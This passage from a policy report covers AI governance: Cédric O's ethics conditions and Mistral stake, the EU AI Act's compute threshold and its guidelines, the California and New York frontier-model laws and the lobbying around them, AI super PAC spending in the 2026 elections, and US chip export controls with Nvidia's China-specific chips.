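O advised Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy from 2017, then served as digital minister from March 2019 to May 2022. In July 2022 he founded Nopeunteo, a consulting company that he wholly owned. Through the company he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. In June 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He and Mensch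 also sat on a generative AI committee that advised the French prime minister.

Former French ministers need clearance for private-sector jobs they take within three years of leaving office. The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), France's public-ethics authority, decides whether a job is compatible with the minister's work in government and can attach binding conditions. It ruled on O's plans a month after he left office, in *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022). According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the HATVP barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government and from owning shares in technology companies.

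The authority set such conditions in two later rulings. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2024-187 du 9 juillet 2024* (2024) cleared O to join the board of Solocal, a digital-services company, and its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024) cleared him to run a new education company. Both barred him from approaching ministers who had served alongside him, or former members of his private office still in public jobs, until three years after they had stopped working together. Until May 2025, he also could not approach the departments that had worked for him. The September ruling also barred his new company from taking a stake in, or working for, any firm that he had supervised, contracted with or made decisions about as a minister in the previous three years. Under the criminal code, a former minister who takes a stake in such a firm risks three years in prison and a €200,000 fine.

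These shareholding rules are narrower than the ban that Corporate Europe Observatory describes. The authority reasoned in September 2024 that O couldn't have made decisions about a company that didn't exist yet. The same would be true of Mistral, which he and his partners founded eleven months after he left office. So his stake probably didn't violate the criminal code, and whether it broke his conditions depends on how much stricter the 2022 ruling was than the code.

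Whether conditions like those of 2024 would cover his lobbying depends on whom he approached. They apply to ministers and government departments but don't mention the president or the European institutions. They also don't clearly cover a former minister whom the government invites onto a committee, though the invitation gives a company much the same access.

Electron Libre, a French news site, cited Bloomberg in reporting that O was a Mistral shareholder. By early 2024 there were reports that the shares had earned him €23 million, presumably on paper, since Mistral wasn't listed on a stock exchange. French senators criticised the arrangement. In June 2024 the ethics authority confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Opening a file is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the authority cleared both of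 his later jobs within four months.

The case came up again in February 2026, when Jean Maïa, the authority's president, appeared before a parliamentary committee considering his reappointment. Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, asked whether the authority had been too permissive with a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied for it in Brussels. Latombe named nobody, but the description fits O. Maïa answered that the case raised the question of whether the authority could make people respect its conditions, and that it had recently adopted a plan to monitor compliance better (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 37*, 2026). The authority forbids fewer than 10% of moves to the private sector and approves about 75% with conditions, so its work depends heavily on being able to enforce them.

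At the hearing in May 2026, O answered the charge that he had changed sides by saying his positions had not changed one iota. He said the model rules he opposed had entered the Act only in September 2023, long after he left government, and that he still supported the original version. He even regretted that the EU had postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which would have applied to his own education business. Nobody at the hearing asked him about the ethics authority's conditions.

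Much of this is convincing. Corporate Europe Observatory contrasts his lobbying with his remark as a minister in 2022 that "we need more regulation". But the draft at that time regulated uses, and supporting that is consistent with opposing a compute threshold. His dates are less convincing, because the Parliament had adopted duties for foundation models in June 2023 and the open letter attacked them the same month. He also told the inquiry that developers above the threshold must seek authorisation, but they only have to notify the Commission.

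Consistency doesn't answer the main objection. A former minister can sincerely believe an argument and still get it a better hearing than others would, while owning shares that would gain value if it succeeded.

### How the presumption works

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, even though the capabilities needed to meet the definition rise as the most advanced models improve.

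A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The notification includes any evidence against the presumption, such as test results showing that the model is well behind the best ones. Such evidence gets easier to find each year for a model just above 10^25.

The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include test results, the number of users and the size of the model. Under these criteria, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. O told the inquiry that he would accept strong duties for developers with very many users, and the Act already partly provides for this. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under these criteria can ask for a reassessment after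 six months if it has new reasons.

The open-source exemption removes only some of a developer's obligations. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The developer then doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU also doesn't need a representative there. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

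The exemption for open models doesn't apply to those with systemic risk. An open model that passes 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute therefore loses the exemption, and its developer takes on the heavier duties at the same time. A model of any size can also lose the exemption if its developer charges for it or restricts who may use it.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires it to amend the number by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission adopts a delegated act alone, and the act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

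### The guidelines of July 2025

Two weeks before the duties for models began to apply, the Commission published guidelines on who had them. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) described the guidelines as partly a response to companies' complaints about the burden. They settled on a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for "general-purpose" models and also covered firms that modify someone else's model. Without some limit on which modifications counted, every company that fine-tuned a chatbot on its own documents might have been considered a model developer.

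Under the Commission's test, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the worked example of 3.6×10^25 FLOP, a third is 1.2×10^25 FLOP. That would cost about $8.4 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, and few firms spend that much on adapting a model.

A downstream firm that can't know how much compute was used to train the original model uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2.3 million. Developers must report their exact compute to regulators but don't have to tell their customers, so the lower figure may often apply. This secrecy protects the original developer, but downstream firms face a stricter test when the model is large.

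*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the submission in Germany's lobby register, objected to a draft rule that added the compute of the original model to that of the modification. Under that rule, a firm that made a small safety fix to a model just below 10^25 could have pushed it over the threshold and become responsible for it. The guidelines' one-third test avoids this problem. The submission also asked the Commission to exclude compute used to generate synthetic data, but the Commission counts it. The Commission also did not grant the submission's request for a threshold of 10^26 before August 2025.

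The document does not name its author. Its proposals would free platforms from responsibility for other developers' models that they host, and lighten the rules for companies that modify their own models, so the author probably does both. They would also treat the licence of Meta's Llama 4 as too restrictive for the open-source exemption, which makes Meta an unlikely author. Several large cloud companies would fit, and the text gives no good reason to pick one. A lobby register should make it easy to see who is making an argument as well as what the argument is.

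### The pressure to raise the number

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany also wanted to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer and prominent voice on the technology's dangers, supported a revision too. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider plans to simplify digital law.

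The European Parliament and Council then reopened the Act. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and explains its changes mainly by delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities for those systems. The threshold remained a separate matter. Bertuzzi had warned in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, though experts and governments had urged one. By late November there was still no public sign of a delegated act.

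The number of models above the threshold is uncertain. *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026), a briefing from the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions, gives more than 30 for May 2026, while another Tech Jacks Solutions page (2026) gives 12 for April. Both cite Epoch AI. The lower figure can't be right, because Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 such models by mid-2025. Thirty is best read as a minimum, and the true number is probably well above it. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would settle the count better than outside estimates.

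There is a good case for a higher threshold, because the Act is aimed at models that match the most advanced ones, and a model trained with 10^25 FLOP usually no longer does. But the grounds for changing the threshold are technical. Article 51 lets the Commission update it to keep up with the state of the art, and does not mention relief for French and German companies. It does mention better algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

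Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would most benefit developers of large open models. Those whose models fall between the two figures would escape the systemic-risk duties and regain the open-source exemption. If the Commission raises the threshold, it should publish the test results that justify the new figure, so that outsiders can judge whether the change is a technical update or a favour to developers.

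The existing compute threshold matters more now that the Commission can enforce the Act's rules for AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, including their compute. Whether the Act's heaviest duties apply currently depends on a developer's own estimate of that compute.

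## American laws on frontier models, 2023 to 2026

In the United States, the compute threshold has been the most stable part of the debate over frontier models. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the figure that European negotiators settled on that December, and the main bills in California and New York kept the American figure. Most of the lobbying was about the provisions attached to the threshold, which lawmakers kept changing. These included a second test based on cost or revenue, the duties of developers above the threshold, and the exemptions.

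The 2023 executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the Federal Register, imposed only a duty to report. A company training or planning to train a model above the threshold had to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. The order did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on those tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.

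### SB 1047 and its second test

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill adopted the federal threshold but required much more than reporting. Developers would have had to take precautions against "critical harms", such as a chemical or biological weapon that causes mass casualties, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August.

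The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) describes the March version, which also covered any model that could be expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. This test would have kept the law up to date as algorithms improved, but it would also have covered increasingly cheap models, eventually including those of small companies. The June version replaced it with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, so a company that owned its chips couldn't escape the law by reporting a lower cost. Start-ups had a good case against the March version, but this change made it much weaker.

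### The limited duty exemption

Developers could avoid most of SB 1047's duties by certifying that a model was harmless. The first drafts called this a "positive safety determination" and required every developer above the threshold to consider whether it could make one. An April draft of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. In the California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024, it worked like this:

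1. Before training began, the developer could decide whether the model qualified, following guidance from the federal standards institute and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, as well as industry best practice.
2. It needed "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. It had to leave a margin for safety and allow for later modifications, including abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to look for them.
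3. It could rely on a comparison, if the new model would be no more capable than an exempt model, or than a model below the threshold that clearly had no hazardous capabilities.
4. It then had to send the Division a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury.
5. If it turned out to be wrong in good faith, it was safe from liability for the mistake if it reported the error within 30 days of completing training and stopped running the model until it met the full duties. A developer that had overlooked a risk already identified by a comparable developer or a standards body had no such protection.

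The California Chamber of Commerce argued that this "effectively places developers in a perpetual catch-22", because they couldn't train a model until they knew whether it qualified, and couldn't know that until they had trained and tested it.

The Chamber was partly right. A developer could train a model without the exemption if it put the safeguards in place first, then claim the exemption after testing. But an exemption claimed before training would have been nearly useless to the leading companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The first developer to pass it would probably have had no comparable model to cite, and would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, the properties of a model that didn't exist yet. The comparison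 would mainly have helped developers repeating what a rival had already done.

The committee agreed that the timing was confusing and abolished the exemption in June. It added that the bill was based on the assumption that models above the threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely. The industry's best argument against the exemption therefore led to full duties for every developer above the threshold, a result the Chamber presumably did not intend.

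The same amendments closed two loopholes. Under the June text, a "derivative" model was exempt from most duties, and an unaltered copy counted as a derivative. A developer could therefore have trained a model, copied it to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The definition of "developer" also left out computing clusters, and the committee wondered whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model there and no longer be covered by the law.

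### The arguments over the bill

Opponents of SB 1047 included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator, Meta and several trade associations. Their best argument concerned open models. Meta, like Mistral, can't control copies of its models once people have downloaded them, but the bill would have made the original developer responsible for reasonable safeguards against harm from modified copies. That responsibility would have passed to someone else only if they fine-tuned the model with at least 3×10^25 FLOP.

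The Assembly committee doubted whether a developer could meet that duty. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI advised that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the training data. A third party could therefore change a model's behaviour with very little computing, yet the original developer remained responsible for the model until the third party had used nearly a third of the computing threshold for a new model. The safest course for a company that published its models' parameters might have been to stop publishing them.

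Opponents also said that the bill relied on safety standards nobody had written yet, and that Congress, not one state, should make such rules. The first objection was fair, but the second was less persuasive because Congress was not close to passing any.

Other claims were weaker. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, dismissed the dangers as "imagined", though the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Many open-source developers feared they would have to build a "kill switch" into models that people had downloaded, but after June the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

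Supporters argued that the bill mostly required what the leading companies already claimed to do. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, endorsed it, and Hinton asked for "legislation with real teeth". The $100 million test excluded anyone who could plausibly be called a small start-up. Economic Security California Action, one of the three sponsors, said the bill would help start-ups because it required cloud companies and frontier developers to publish uniform prices. Amazon, Google and Microsoft control much of the computing power that small AI companies need, and without this rule could give better terms to firms they had invested in.

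On the whole, the supporters had the stronger arguments about start-ups and the opponents about open models.

In July 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, mainly so that it punished companies for harm they caused instead of letting the state police their precautions beforehand. In August Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalties, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. This is the clearest case in California of a change following one company's request. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it.

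Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The law firm Foley (2024) highlights his argument that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This is a reasonable criticism of compute thresholds, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold and much lighter duties. The weight of the duties probably mattered more to him than his veto message suggested.

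### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research group led by Dan Hendrycks, also sponsored SB 1047. In July 2024 the online publication Pirate Wires reported that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests and secures AI models. The allegation was that he stood to profit because the bill would require developers to pay outside auditors, and Gray Swan might become one.

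Hendrycks responded by giving up his shares and said he would stay on as an unpaid adviser. He said he gave up the shares to send a clear signal, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same with their own investments, but none of the prominent ones did.

The concern was legitimate. Hendrycks held no public office, so the conflict rules for officials didn't apply to him, but lawmakers would have wanted to know about the shares when they weighed his advice, and he should have disclosed this private interest earlier. The documents don't show that the shares influenced the bill. Outside auditing was still optional in the June text, and the Assembly committee made it compulsory from 2028. By April, however, the Future of Life Institute, a separate safety group, had asked for compulsory audits, and the Senate committee's staff had taken up the idea. Audits are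 also an obvious requirement to include in a safety law.

The people who exposed these ties had interests of their own. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, worked for the venture capital firm Founders Fund. Among the bill's opponents, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote an influential article, and Andreessen Horowitz was an investor in her start-up, World Labs. These interests do not make anyone's arguments wrong, but readers would have been better informed if each side had disclosed such ties alongside its arguments.

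### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts that included Li for recommendations. They favoured transparency, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around it. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

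| Text | Compute threshold | Cost or revenue test | Main duties | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for mainly biological models | None | Report training, security and test results to the government | None |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP, or 3×10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training compute above $100 million | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk; audits; incident reports within 72 hours | Limited duty exemption, until June 2024 |
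| SB 53, 2025 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: basic transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework | Designated federal rules can replace state incident reporting |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Training compute above $100 million | Safety protocol; no release at unreasonable risk; incident reports within 72 hours | Academic research at universities |
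| RAISE Act as rewritten, March 2026 (in force January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also disclose owners and pay fees | Academic research; Empire AI, a public research consortium; federal incident reporting, as in SB 53 |

SB 53 lets large developers decide most of the substance of their own safety rules. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write a framework that explains how it identifies catastrophic risks, what it does about them, and how it uses outside testers. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds but is legally required to follow the framework. The state can't block a release, and audits are no longer compulsory. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

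The revenue test also determines who can be fined. Under both SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, only large developers face fines, so a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could ignore even the basic duties without being fined.

Even the fines for large developers are small. SB 1047's June text allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest model it covered. New York's legislature wrote those dollar amounts into the RAISE Act as fixed maximums. The rewritten Act cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the European maximum of 3% would be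 $15 million.

The biggest loss in New York was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included the ban, but the rewritten Act has no equivalent. The rewrite also dropped the rule on distilled models, which applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. That rule would have covered a smaller copy that a leading laboratory made of its own best model, but not one that an outsider distilled from the same model for $6 million.

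Industry pressure clearly played a part in the changes to New York's bill. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they came after lobbying by technology companies conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul said the original was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). There was also a public-interest argument for copying California, since two different sets of paperwork for the same model make nobody safer. But keeping the release ban and adding it to California's duties would also have been consistent with that argument.

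New York kept some rules stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the Act (New York State Senate, 2026), a large developer can't operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement that names its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5% or more. This list could help reveal officials' ties to AI companies, though the Act clearly requires the state to publish only which developers have filed, not who owns them.

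### The charge against safety-minded laboratories

Critics have long suspected that Anthropic and its allies want regulation because it would hurt competitors. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The next month David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser and an investor in AI companies, accused it of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported the law's revenue test to protect start-ups, and that the law's main duties fell on Anthropic itself.

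Amodei is right about the text of the laws. Stigler's theory predicts that established companies will ask for rules that keep newcomers out, but SB 53 exempts newcomers from its heavier duties. The law also doesn't cover a company that fine-tunes someone else's large model unless that company itself uses more than 10^26 FLOP. And in 2024 Anthropic asked for a weaker SB 1047, which doesn't fit a strategy of raising rivals' costs.

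A subtler version of the charge, that rules can favour one large company over another, is more plausible, because a rule is least burdensome to the companies that already follow it. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic was among the first to publish one, so requiring them added little work for it and might have added more for a less prepared rival. SB 1047's duties for modified copies would have burdened Meta much more than Anthropic, which doesn't publish its models' parameters. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks and closed models, and they didn't campaign for SB 1047, so self-interest alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position very well. A sincere belief in the danger explains more of it, though a company can hold such a belief and also benefit from it.

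The more realistic risk of regulatory capture may come from private donations to public projects. SB 1047 would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Future of Life Institute warned in 2024 that relying on private donations to fund it could lead to regulatory capture. SB 53 revived CalCompute and still allows the University of California to accept private donations for it.

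### Campaign money

In 2025 both sides moved into elections, mainly through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light rules and a single national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Public First, with substantial backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports these figures and donors, and puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate races.

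The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which disliked the act, spent more than $8.1 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not give Leading the Future an opponent of regulation in his place. The rewritten RAISE Act was already law by then, so Leading the Future presumably spent the money mainly to warn other legislators. Bores thought the spending had the opposite effect. He told Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

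Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. In late October, Sledge calculated in The Intercept that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He also reported that Leading the Future had moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

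Its largest expenditure in a close general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans whom either camp supported in the closest races also lost. It ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

These results show little about whether money can buy AI policy. Republicans did badly in general in 2026, so the Republican candidates' defeats may have had nothing to do with AI. Wins can also mislead. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains how the cryptocurrency industry's groups raised their success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who were certain to win. Most of Leading the Future's general-election money also went to safe seats. A safe winner may still be grateful for the money or afraid of losing it, but counting seats doesn't measure either effect. Hall and Deardorff's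 theory would suggest that how much work these members do on AI bills will be better evidence.

### Federal override and the new Congress

Companies that had failed to stop state laws could still ask the federal government to override them. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes SB 53 as a state law that followed Congress's failure to act.

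Trump then tried to override state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out the likely arguments. The government might claim that compulsory safety reports are compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts, or that a state law burdens interstate commerce because a developer can't easily run a different model in each state. The government could also withhold federal funds.

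An executive order can't repeal a state law, however, so the agencies have to persuade a court or Congress has to legislate. The commerce argument also looks weaker against a transparency law than it would have been against SB 1047, since a developer can publish one report for the whole country without changing its model. State legislators prepared for a challenge. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and both states allow developers to follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports if one is adopted. In August 2025, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers that followed federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules, but it got only the provision on incident reports.

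Federal policy has moved a little closer to the states'. In May 2026 several leading developers agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to their new models, and an executive order soon after set up voluntary government review of "covered frontier models". According to EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried about its effect on innovation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the final order does not require developers to get a license. The order does little to replace the state laws, because a company can decline to take part.

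The midterm elections made a simple override less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of their agenda. They have little reason to cancel the laws of California and New York without replacing them. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, so the most plausible federal law is probably a bargain in which companies accept national duties in exchange for an end to state ones. Both camps could accept some version of that and would then lobby over its threshold and exemptions.

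The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By that date, California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendation on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". SB 1047's June amendments would have let a state agency change the compute threshold. Under SB 53, however, the department can only advise the legislature, so companies that want a higher threshold in California will have to persuade legislators to vote for it publicly.

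## American chip export controls and their exceptions, 2022 to mid-2026

BIS sets the American limits on chip performance itself, without the legislative vote that California's threshold for AI models requires. It changed its rules several times between October 2022 and January 2026. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, had the most at stake and lobbied throughout.

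### How a chip comes under control

BIS keeps a list of controlled items with technical limits for each. A company needs a licence to export a chip that exceeds those limits to certain countries, unless a licence exception covers the sale. BIS and other departments review each licence application under one of three policies. They normally approve applications under a presumption of approval, normally refuse them under a presumption of denial, and judge each on its facts under case-by-case review. A chip maker can therefore reach a restricted market by designing a chip below the limits, qualifying for an exception, or getting the government to change the review policy.

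Since October 2023 the main limit has been on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits per number

Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so the first two terms give the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

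The usual limit is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The H100 performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368, about half the limit. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps the comparison fair, because chips usually work faster on shorter numbers. The A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP is 4,992 either way.

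### Designing chips below the limits

Under the first rule, from October 2022, a chip needed a licence for export to China only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and had an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips.

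Nvidia therefore kept the processing speed and reduced the interconnect speed. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the A800, a version of the A100 for China, had an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, with its other main specifications nearly unchanged. An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls*, said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". TechPowerUp (2023) reported that Nvidia then halved the interconnect speed of one version of the H100, from 600 to 300 gigabytes per second, and sold it in China as the H800.

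This was legal, and any company with customers in China would have been tempted to do it. But it showed that the interconnect test was badly chosen. A slower connection makes training less efficient, but engineers can partly work around it, and the H800 was otherwise more than three times as fast as the A100 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had set out to control. A year later, BIS acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that chips it had not restricted could be nearly as good for training AI models as those it had.

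The October 2023 rule dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small, efficient ones. The limits now form two tiers:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
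| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

Nvidia soon had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, described them as "perfectly straddling the line". *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the chips' data-sheet speeds, and converting these to TPP with the formula above supports that description. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just below the lower tier's limit of 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is below 3.2. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, also just under 3.2. The L2's TPP of 1,544 is below 1,600, where the limits start.

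The H20's density is low because Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as in the H100 and disabled much of it. The unused area still counts, so a chip that wastes silicon can meet a density limit that a smaller chip with the same performance would exceed.

The 2023 limits also did not cover memory speed. During inference, when a model writes an answer, the chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes per second to and from memory, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100. It was poor for training but good for inference, just as developers were starting to get more of their models' abilities from inference. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit in a way that enabled AI, she would control it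 "the very next day", but Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025.

BIS can respond to such designs by revising its limits. In 2023, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted press reports that BIS expected to do so at least once a year. Each revision leads chip makers to redesign their products, though, and they can do this almost as quickly as officials can write a rule. A limit on several measures at once would be harder to design around, but it would also catch more harmless chips.

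Public comments helped shape the 2023 changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed the first rule without asking for comments beforehand, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. It then received 43 submissions. One complained that only a small group of experts could understand the rule, which BIS denied, though it did simplify the calculation. According to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), public comments were also among the reasons for removing the interconnect test, so consultation can also make a rule stricter.

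The 2023 rule also requires exporters to get a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This prevents a Chinese company from buying the chips without a licence through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. The rule is harder to apply when a buyer's owners or customers are unclear, which is the issue in the Megaspeed inquiry.

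### Consumer chips and the notification exception

Powerful gaming chips can also run AI models, but BIS didn't want to restrict video games. It therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centres. The exemption is automatic, and manufacturers apply it to their own products.

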